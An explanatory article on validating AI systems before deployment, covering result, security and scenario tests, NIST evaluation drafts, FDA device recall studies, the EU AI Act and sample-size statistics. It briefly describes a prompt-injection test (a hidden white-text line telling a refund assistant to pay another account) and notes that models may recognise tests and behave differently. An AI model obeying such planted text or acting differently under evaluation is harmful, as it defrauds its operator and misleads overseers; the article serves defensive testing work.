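# Validating an AI model before deployment: result checks, security tests and scenario tests

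## What validating an AI model means

Validating an AI model means checking, with evidence, that it does what its intended use requires in the conditions of that use. The model might predict which hospital patients will get worse overnight, answer taxpayers' questions, or run as an agent (a language model that takes actions such as sending email or changing records). Developers normally test such models before they sell or publish them, but their tests cannot cover every deployment environment. A deployment environment is everything a system encounters in use: the users, the data, the tools and permissions, the organisation's procedures, and anyone who may want to attack it.

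Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which checks whether the builders followed their specification. Suppose a bank orders a credit model that must use twelve named fields and return a score within 200 milliseconds. Verification checks whether the delivered model does both. A model can meet the whole specification and still turn down the wrong applicants, so validation checks whether its scores are good for the people who apply to this bank.

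The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes verification from validation in the same way. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the outline of a future standard, takes both definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. NIST adds that whoever validates a system must know the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation that will use it, whereas a verifier can work from the specification. A developer with many customers can therefore verify its model once for all of them but cannot, on its own, validate it for each. In the playbook to its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST makes roughly the same distinction when it asks organisations to find test procedures that show whether a system is functioning as claimed and whether it is fit for purpose.

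### The model and the system around it

A model by itself is a large set of learned numbers that turns an input into an output. People use it as part of a system, which also includes its prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its data sources, its tools, the permissions that come with those tools, and the people who review its work. Changing any of these other parts can change the outcome even if the model stays the same. For example, a mediocre model that drafts letters is tolerable when a clerk reads and corrects every one, but without the clerk its mistakes go straight to customers.

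The knowledge needed for a validation is also split between different parties. NIST observes that a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will apply it, while the end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. This makes it easy to test only the model by mistake. In NIST's example, an organisation that interprets "system security" as the security of the model will get findings that leave out the infrastructure and therefore do not describe the security of the system.

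Testing the whole system is harder than testing the model alone. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher in AI evaluation at Stanford University, calls the situation "a mess" and explains that there are more sources of variance as testing expands from the model to the system to several interacting agents.

### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

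A payroll program follows rules that a programmer wrote. The tax tables give one right answer for any salary, so a tester can compare the program's output with that answer, try the values at the edge of each tax band, and read the code where something looks odd. Testers also break large programs into units, test each unit, and then test how the units work together.

A learned model gives testers much less to check against than conventional software does, because it learned its behaviour from examples and nobody can write down in advance the right summary of every possible email. NIST warns that some requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria, and that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models. Testing the system unit by unit also works poorly, because engineers cannot easily predict how an erratic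 model will affect the software they build on top of it. The number of cases adds to the difficulty. An assistant with five kinds of user, four languages, six tools and three permission levels has 360 combinations to test, even before testers vary the questions.

Evaluators can only test a sample of a model's possible inputs, so their findings are likelihoods, and these depend heavily on which inputs they choose. Suppose a model reads scanned forms correctly 95% of the time and phone photographs of forms 70% of the time. If the developer's test set contains nine scans for every photograph, the model scores 92.5%. At a charity whose clients send photographs 60% of the time, the same model will score 80%, which raises the error rate from 7.5% to 20%.

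Careful statistics within the test set do not solve this problem. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, reports that NIST now separates benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate for the broader population of similar questions, because the two can differ. This distinction improves on quoting a bare score, but it would not have revealed the problem to the charity, because a larger set of forms like those in the test set would still be mostly scans. NIST also treats all evaluation results as time-bound, especially those for AI, because the environment can drift away from the data the model relies on and some systems keep learning after release.

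### Three checks that find different faults

An adequate validation has to check separately whether a system's outputs are right often enough, whether an attacker can make it act against its owner's interests, and whether it acts sensibly in the situations it will face in use. A hypothetical online shop illustrates all three checks. The shop wants an assistant, built on a language model, that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to €200.

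Result validation checks whether a model's outputs are right often enough for the intended use, using data independent of its training. The shop takes 500 past emails that the developer never had, asks experienced staff to record the correct decision for each, and compares these with the assistant's decisions. It finds that the assistant allows thirty days for returning furniture, while the shop's rule is fourteen. A security test would miss this fault because no attacker is involved, and a scenario test with a few dozen staged situations might not include a furniture return. Before testing, the shop should define "often enough" with a numerical acceptance criterion, such as wrong decisions on no more than 2% of emails.

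Independent test data matters because a model can score well on material it has already seen. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST has begun to offer testing as a service, using blind datasets that it withholds from developers so that no one can train on them. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good score is credible evidence about those tasks, but the shop would still need to test the model on its own emails.

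Security validation tests whether an attacker can make the system fail, leak data or misuse its permissions. For example, a tester sends the shop an email with a line of white text on a white background, which instructs the assistant to pay the refund into a different account. This technique, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material that a language model reads in order to redirect the model. If the assistant obeys, the shop has a serious vulnerability. Testing on its 500 past emails would not have exposed it, even if the assistant had scored 99%, because those emails all came from honest customers.

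*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats red teaming, the practice of playing the attacker, as a foundational part of safety and security evaluation. NIST notes that people in AI use the term in ways that conflict with one another and with its use in other fields. The list of attacks to try is also growing, and in November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks against agents. Passing these tests addresses only the risk of attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* points out that a technically secure system can still harm people, such as the shop's furniture customers, through incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

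A scenario test puts the system in a specified situation from its deployment environment and checks what it does. For example, the shop's testers set up a copy of the payment service that completes a refund but returns an error. The assistant reads the error, tries again, and pays the customer twice. Result validation would have marked this as a success because the decision to refund was correct, and a security test would have missed it because nobody attacked the system. Testers take these situations from the operational design domain, the stated conditions within which the system should work.

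The three checks partly overlap. A scenario can include an attacker, and a large enough sample of real emails will contain some strange situations. But each check tests something different, so an organisation that has run only one should not use its result in place of the other two.

All of this happens before release, whereas an output check examines a single output in live use, before anyone acts on it. Result validation produces an error rate that helps the shop decide whether to release the system, while an output check only determines whether one refund decision is right. If the assistant handles 1,000 emails a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes 20 wrong decisions daily. A clerk who reviews every decision and catches three-quarters of the errors leaves five. That review is useful, but the share of errors the clerk catches is also a property of the system that someone has to measure.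 A shop that skips result validation because "a person looks at everything" is relying on a catch rate it hasn't measured.

### The validation gap

The validation gap is the difference between what the tests covered and what someone must know to justify the intended use. For the shop, it might include emails in Polish, the Christmas rush, and a clerk at the end of a long shift.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. The panel adds that reliable testing has become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness), which may change their behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of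 humans losing control of AI systems, likewise told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. These are expert judgements about a general tendency, and the size of the gap for any particular product has to be determined by studying that product.

A modest first step is to document how the measurement setting differs from the deployment environment. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists this among the actions that NIST recommends for measuring AI risk, along with measuring performance under stress and defining the system's operating limits.

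Benchmarks, the ready-made question sets that developers use to compare models, do little to close the gap for a system like the shop's. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well on tasks that are subjective or changing, or that have a human in the loop. The refund assistant's task fails to meet at least two of these conditions. Organisations short of time still use benchmarks to decide what to buy and deploy, and there is no settled method to offer them instead. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

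### TEVV and the TEVV-Athlon draft

American guidance usually calls this work TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In its 2025 outline, NIST uses evaluation as the umbrella term for any documented judgement of how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations, each with a particular goal. Testing is one of many methods, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure that measures defined characteristics. An organisation can therefore do part of its validation without tests, for example by interviewing users. It can also run thousands of tests without validating anything if no one has connected them to the intended use. A vendor's assurance that a product "has undergone extensive testing" does not show that the product has been validated.

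NIST designed the outline as a general framework and left out specific methods because, in its view, the field is moving too fast to standardise them. It is firmer about reporting, and says evaluators should state what they could and could not measure, how uncertain and how generalisable the results are, and why they put one objective ahead of another. NIST plans to turn the outline into a "zero draft", a thorough proposal that it will hand to the committee representing the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. When it updated the project page on 30 July 2026, the document was still an outline, while the companion draft on documentation had reached its first public version.

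NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also known as NIST AI 200-2, as an initial public draft on 7 August 2026. It describes how an organisation can build an assessment to suit its own objectives. The finished assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", puts a system through a set of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework is meant to cover systems ranging from statistical machine learning models to agents.

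The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name. For the shop they might go as follows:

1. Articulate and organize: the shop states what it needs to know, for instance whether the assistant can issue refunds without a clerk.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the email sample, the attacks and the faulty payment service.
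3. Apply and measure: it runs them.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it works out what the results support, and what they leave unknown, before anyone decides on release.

Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, approves of the lack of a standard list of tests. He notes that NIST cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, and that it advises combining several kinds of evaluation and including real-world testing. He would ask of any evaluation report what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose these measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test, which is the validation gap.

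Marks does not discuss the drawbacks of this flexibility. Two firms can both follow the four stages and produce evidence that nobody can compare, and without common pass marks, a firm can set itself easy ones. A buyer who hears that a vendor has completed a TEVV-Athlon learns something about the vendor's procedure but still has to ask what it contained.

Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, and no revised version had turned up by early December. A search for one under "AI" may miss it, because an executive order of September 2026 has federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The news list on NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page showed no new TEVV-Athlon on 4 December. NIST's latest evaluation draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*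 (2026), dates from 24 November, covers a different subject and is numbered SP 2400-801. The attack taxonomy of 9 November belongs to the same new series, so a revised TEVV-Athlon may well appear under an SP 2400 number instead of AI 200-2.

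## How often the checks are missing, and why

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and no public register shows which organisations validated their models before release. Medicine comes closest to having one, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has allowed onto the market, summaries of the evidence behind its decisions, and a database of recalls. In other fields, the evidence comes mostly from surveys and whatever developers choose to disclose.

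### The record in medicine

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI medical devices without reported clinical validation are recalled more often (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). In November 2024 they matched all 950 devices then on the FDA's list to the recall database. They sorted the devices by whether the FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial, which enrols patients first and then records what happens to them.

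Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that took the same regulatory route. Because one device can produce many events, a hospital can't use the 43.4% to estimate how likely a new device is to fail early. The better figures for that are the percentages of devices recalled, about 3.4% within one year of clearance and about 8.2% within five.

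Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, 2.8 times the odds would mean they recalled a little over 10% of comparable devices without reported validation.

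The study found an association, and because it relied on public summaries, it counted manufacturers that validated a device but didn't report it as having done no validation. It also left out software fixes that nobody labelled as recalls, and had only a short follow-up period for devices cleared after 2022.

A recall is a crude sign of a missed check. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, listed the reasons for 113 recalls in a set of 691 devices. Some involved low battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Checking a model's outputs on new patients would have caught none of these, but it might well have caught others, such as a test with low sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a device detects). The odds ratio therefore supports the view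 that unvalidated devices go wrong more often, but it doesn't show how many recalls validation would have prevented.

Buyers can learn little about the original tests from the summaries for the same 691 devices, which the FDA cleared up to July 2023. Lin and colleagues found that 323 summaries (46.7%) omitted the study design and 564 (81.6%) omitted the number of test sites. Among those that gave the number, the median was four. Only 166 summaries included sensitivity. From most of these summaries, a rural clinic could not tell whether anyone had tested the device on patients like its own.

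Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, applied a stricter standard by looking for registered prospective trials. They could link 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 to such trials, although their table classes four of the 34 as retrospective. Three devices had a trial that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

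These counts depend heavily on the search method. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open in full, and counted peer-reviewed publications only if they came out of the registered trials. They counted 12 devices this way, or 0.9%. Lin and colleagues searched two literature databases by device and manufacturer name and found at least one peer-reviewed publication for 272 of their 691 devices, or 39.4%. The title's "3 actually tested" is therefore too strong. A safer conclusion is that evidence of benefit to patients is very rare, while published evidence of some kind is fairly common.

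Manufacturers can also reasonably reply that they met the legal requirement. Nearly all these devices (96.7% of those that Lin and colleagues examined) reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, under which a manufacturer must show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Not every tool needs a trial, either. THINQ, a brain-imaging program in the sample, was compared with images that experts had labelled and tested on repeat scans to see whether its measurements stayed the same. That may be enough for a program that measures what a specialist can also measure. Stored images are not enough to test a program that decides which patient a doctor sees first, because its value depends on what the doctor then does.

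Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record how much each device does on its own or how closely doctors supervise it, so it is unclear from their figures how many of the 1,323 devices without a registered trial should have had one. They acknowledge that a lack of public evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA also monitors devices in ways it does not publish. Still, equivalence to an older device is a weak substitute for testing, because the older device may never have had a rigorous clinical test.

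### Security checks and published tests of agents

Figures on security validation are self-reported. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents reported that their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% the year before. The 64% consists of 40% who review their tools periodically and 24% who review them once. About a third had no process.

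The survey ran from late August to the start of October 2025 and drew 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries. According to the World Economic Forum, they included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives, with the rest from universities, civil society and the public sector. The earlier figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which had 321 respondents. Neither sample was random, so a change in who answered could account for some of the 27-point rise. In random samples of these sizes, chance alone would not produce a rise that large, because the margin of error would be about five points for the earlier survey and three for the later one.

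The World Economic Forum asked whether organisations have "a process in place" to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them, and 64% said yes. Either a one-page vendor questionnaire or a week of attempted prompt injections would justify that answer, and people responsible for security have a reason to give it. The 64% is therefore probably a ceiling on the share of these organisations that test anything. The 36% who answered no are probably more reliable, since few security officers would invent a failing of their own.

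Developers of AI agents publish little about safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. For 25 of them, the developer had disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's tests and risks) that dealt with the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine agents, so some reported how well their products performed without disclosing internal safety results.

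The Index measures what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents, and they distinguished "none found" from confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some companies that disclosed no results may well have tested their agents. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm run a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. The distinction between untested agents and unpublished tests is of limited use to a buyer, because results the buyer cannot see do not help justify deploying the product.

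### Testing the explanations

Commentators most often blame pressure to release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that competition between AI companies rewards quick deployment over careful evaluation. The World Economic Forum likewise says that the drive to adopt new AI features often outpaces security readiness. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe how this might work in medicine: investors value a startup largely by whether it has FDA clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. A company that runs a trial therefore spends time and money for little financial return.

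All of this is plausible, but none of these papers measured it. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6) and tentatively attribute this to investors' demands for faster launches. Their calculation adjusts for whether a device had reported validation, so the higher odds are not evidence that public companies skip validation. They may partly reflect sales, since these companies made 98.7% of the recalled units and a product used in many hospitals has more people to notice its faults.

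Clinical validation was missing for 96.9% of the recalled devices that smaller public companies made, 77.7% of those that established public companies made and 40% of those that private companies made. The high rate for smaller public companies fits the idea that shareholders press them to launch early. The lower rate for private companies doesn't fit well with the explanation that startups skip validation under pressure, because startups are mostly private. However, private companies had only about 8% of the recalls, so their rate is based on a handful of devices. Pressure to release probably plays some part, but the size of its effect is unknown.

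There is better evidence that checks go missing when several organisations share responsibility for a system. Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and most of their makers buy the model from someone else. A customer then configures the agent and connects it to the customer's own records. NIST describes a split in knowledge between developer and end user. Here the platform is a third party between them, and each of the three could reasonably assume that another had done the testing. Staufer and colleagues note that companies selling tools for building agents often offer safeguards as optional modules and leave the customer to set them up.

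Products controlled by a single company are better documented, as expected if divided control is a cause. All four agents with their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) come from companies that also make the model. Information was missing for 66% of the safety fields for business agents, which customers tend to configure themselves, compared with 44% for chat agents. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also rich and closely watched, which could explain their better documentation. Divided control also cannot be the whole explanation. Perplexity controls its Comet browser and has direct access to the environment the agent works in, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet and no third-party testing.

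A shortage of suitable data is harder to assess as a cause. Validating a model at a site requires examples from that site with correct answers attached, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that hospitals keep their records in different formats and define outcomes differently. By the time a trial across several hospitals ends, the developer may have replaced the version under test. These problems explain why large prospective trials are rare, but not why nearly half of the FDA summaries give no study design, since stating one requires no data.

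Correct answers can also be expensive, because experts have to supply them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the economics of this problem for public benchmarks. Whoever builds a benchmark pays the full cost, C, of making it a valid measure, but captures only a fraction, α, of the value, V, that valid measurement has for everyone. A private producer therefore invests to maximise αV − C rather than the net benefit to society, V − C, and because α is less than 1, it invests too little. For example, if a test set costs €40,000 and is worth €100,000 to all its users together, a company that can earn only 30% of that value, or €30,000, will not build it.

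The argument is sound given its assumptions, but it covers shared benchmarks. A shop that has its own staff label 500 old emails keeps the whole benefit, so α is close to 1 and the argument gives the shop no reason to underinvest. Esposito and Zhang also focus on questions that few people can write, because they must be hard enough to separate the best models. Many deployers need only the judgement of their own experienced staff, so their lack of labels looks more like an unbudgeted cost than a real barrier.

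Independent checks in particular are missing because outsiders lack access. Vadlamani and colleagues write that, usually, a company's own teams can examine the model and its training data, an outside auditor gets partial access, and independent researchers can only send inputs and read outputs. In medicine, Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers of 612 of the 691 devices (88.6%) had put no test data online, although the share of devices with test data online rose from 1.6% before 2021 to 28.4% from 2021 onwards.

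People with restricted access to a model can still check its outputs. Outside security researchers found prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025, and other outside researchers found that the Epic sepsis model, a warning tool in use at more than half of US hospitals, had missed 67% of sepsis cases. An organisation that uses a model can compare its outputs with what happened if it keeps records and its contract allows the comparison. It needs access to the model's internals only to find out why the model fails. Secrecy towards outsiders also does not explain why a developer would skip its own tests.

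The best-supported explanation is that rules rarely require the checks. The FDA's three routes to market allow a rough comparison. The 510(k) route relies on equivalence to an existing device, the De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and premarket approval, the strictest route, is typically for high-risk devices. Lin and colleagues found no reported safety assessment for 486 of 668 devices on the 510(k) route (72.8%), 9 of 20 on the De Novo route (45%) and one of three with premarket approval. The stricter routes have very few devices, which may also differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with manufacturers reporting what the regulator asks for.

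After the FDA recommended more transparency and better monitoring of safety and bias in 2021, the share of devices with a reported check for demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, but the share with reported safety results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Even business agent platforms that publish no tests of the agent commonly hold certificates for general security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which corporate customers often demand. Companies seem able to document a good deal when a regulator or a large customer insists on it.

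### Legal duties to test

US law on medical devices has not changed much. The 510(k) route requires some testing, but a manufacturer that can show equivalence does not have to run an independent prospective trial. As Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, FDA guidance recommends prospective trials but does not require them, even for high-risk technologies. The White House accord of September 2026, which applies to AI companies more widely, is voluntary.

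Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or granting clearances that expire without confirming data. Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further. They propose tests on varied existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards a trial of at least 2,000 people across several centres. They defend the figure of 500 by noting that most current trials are smaller, which is an odd justification because the number of patients a study needs depends on how common the condition is and the size of the error it must detect. Their scheme would also apply much the same requirements to a program that measures brain volume as to one that decides on treatment.

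The European Union has made validation a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems but has postponed the date it takes effect. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires the provider of such a system, usually its developer, to test it before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose. These thresholds are effectively acceptance criteria. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to people who try to alter the system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Together, the articles require the provider to validate results and security, but neither requires the organisation that uses the system to repeat the tests on its own data.

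Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release, outside the supervised test environments that the Act calls sandboxes. The national authority must approve the test plan, the people involved must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed parts of the EU AI Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or safety components of such products. These sections include Articles 9 and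 15. Article 60 is in Chapter VI, so this postponement does not cover it.

The testing duties apply to the bank's credit model from December 2027 and to a hospital's warning model, if it counts as a medical device, from August 2028. The shop's refund assistant is in neither group, so these articles will not require anyone to test whether it pays the right refunds, although the shop's customers have had to be told since August 2026 that they are dealing with an AI system.

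The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards appear, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further extension. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Someone worried about missing checks could accept her description of the delay but object that it leaves too little testing required, because the Act's main duties to test do not apply to anyone until December 2027.

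Some systems will be exempt from those duties for longer. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate terms apply to systems intended for public authorities. A company's recruitment model released in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore remain in use for years without its provider having to meet Article 9.

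## Setting the acceptance criteria and the amount of testing

Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers to set thresholds in advance, but lets them choose the numbers. Most organisations outside its scope have no legal requirement to set thresholds but still need them. They need to decide how often the system may fail and how many cases to test to show that it fails less often than that. Both decisions depend on a precise statement of what the system should do.

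### Turning "it works" into a testable claim

A testable claim about an AI system specifies the task, the users, the conditions, the actions the system may take, the kinds of failure, how serious each kind is and the highest rate of each that the organisation will tolerate. "The refund agent works" is not testable because it doesn't specify which requests to try, what counts as a failure or how many failures are too many. Published scores often omit most of these details. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, complain that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely comes with an explanation of what it is 11% of, for which users or under which conditions.

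Take a larger version of the online shop, with a language-model agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day. Its claim might read as follows:

> In its present version (model, prompt, tools and refund rules), the agent handles refund requests that customers email to the shop about orders from the past two years. Customers write in English, German or Polish and sometimes attach photographs. They send about 10,000 requests a day, and up to 20,000 before Christmas, when the payment service is sometimes slow or returns errors. The agent may read the orders of the customer who wrote, refund up to €200 per order to the original means of payment, reply to the customer, or pass the request to a clerk. It may do nothing else. It passes at most a fifth of requests to clerks, and the rate of each kind of failure, as a share of all requests received, is below the limit in the table with 95% confidence.

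| Kind of failure | Average cost | Highest tolerable rate | Failures a day at that rate | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision: refuses a valid refund or grants an invalid one | €15 | 1 in 50 | 200 | €3,000 |
| Wrong payment: pays twice, or pays the wrong amount or account | €150 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | €1,500 |
| Data leak: reveals another customer's details | €10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days | €1,000 |

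The shop set these limits by deciding how much it could afford to lose each day to each kind of failure, then dividing that amount by the number of daily requests times the cost of one failure. For wrong payments, €1,500 ÷ (10,000 × €150) gives 1 in 1,000. The costs should include harm to customers as well as the shop's own losses. It helps to work out how often each failure would occur before testing starts, because a manager who may accept "1 in 100,000" without much thought might well want a stricter limit on learning that it means a leak every ten days.

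The definition of a failure matters as much as the limit. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication, requests times failure rate, to estimate how many incidents a language model will cause in use. It repeats the estimate under three definitions of failure: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. The shop has to make similar choices beforehand, such as whether a refund that reaches the right account a week late counts as a wrong payment.

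The limit on passing requests to clerks rules out a useless agent that meets all three failure limits by handing over every request. Deliberate attacks need a separate claim. An attacker who finds one email that works can send it a thousand times, so a failure rate for ordinary requests does not cover such attacks.

### Why the conditions are part of the claim

An error rate holds only for a particular mix of inputs, as with the charity's photographed forms, and that mix can change after release. Suppose the agent decides wrongly on 1% of requests in English and German and 11% of those in Polish. If 10% of requests are in Polish, the overall error rate is 2%, which is the shop's limit. If the shop then advertises in Poland and the Polish share rises to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 4% without any change to the agent.

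Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, where they argue that the conditions of use are "part of the claim itself". They propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators start from the decision they have to make and work out what evidence it needs, rather than starting from whatever data they have. The contract sets out what the evaluators measure, in which conditions, over how many opportunities to fail, and how failures get into the records.

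California has published how often self-driving test cars disengaged, meaning that automated driving stopped and a person took over. Companies chose their own routes and vehicles, so a low count could mean a good system or easy roads. US federal crash reports have a different weakness. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for companies that don't.

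The shop could make the same mistakes with its own records. If it counts complaints, it will find out about most of the refunds the agent wrongly refused but very few of those it paid twice, because customers seldom complain about being overpaid. It could also confuse requests with decisions. If the agent passes a fifth of requests to clerks, it makes only 2,400 decisions in 3,000 requests, so a test that needs 3,000 decisions would take 3,750 requests.

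Lin, Guo and colleagues' position paper has no new data and is mainly about comparisons between systems. Their point about conditions doesn't depend on new data, though, and it applies equally to a single system with a fixed limit. It also means that the shop can remove Polish from its claim if it can't collect enough Polish requests for a test. It then has to send every Polish email to a clerk, because narrowing the claim achieves nothing if the agent keeps answering the same customers.

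### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment on a fraction *p* of requests, and the shop tests *n* independent requests that represent the conditions in its claim. Each request has a chance of 1 − *p* of going right, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a run without failures would be very unlikely. By convention, the shop rules out any *p* for which the chance of such a run is below 5%, and finds the boundary by solving

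(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*, and the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean cases is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug researchers use it for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI models and gives the exact requirements of 2,995 clean cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000.

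A test with a few failures can still support the claim if it includes more cases. For one failure, the shop adds the chances of seeing none and of seeing one. When failures are rare, the sum is about e⁻ˣ(1 + *x*), where *x* = *np* is the expected number of failures. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *x* = 4.74, so the upper bound on *p* is about 4.74/*n*. For two failures, the expression is e⁻ˣ(1 + *x* + *x*²/2), and the bound is about 6.3/*n*. Scholz (2007) derives the exact bounds.

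| Limit | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (wrong decisions) | 150 | 237 | 315 |
| 1 in 1,000 (wrong payments) | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 (data leaks) | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

The shop can use one sample to check several limits. If it tests the agent on 3,000 requests for wrong payments, it can also check them for wrong decisions. If the agent makes at most 47 wrong decisions (about 1.6%), the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. An observed rate of 1.9% would not be enough, because an agent with a true rate of 2% could easily produce it by chance.

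The 95% means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a clean run of 3,000 would happen at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe, and a clean run does not show that the rate is zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm and how many patients they studied. Both questions suit AI tests well.

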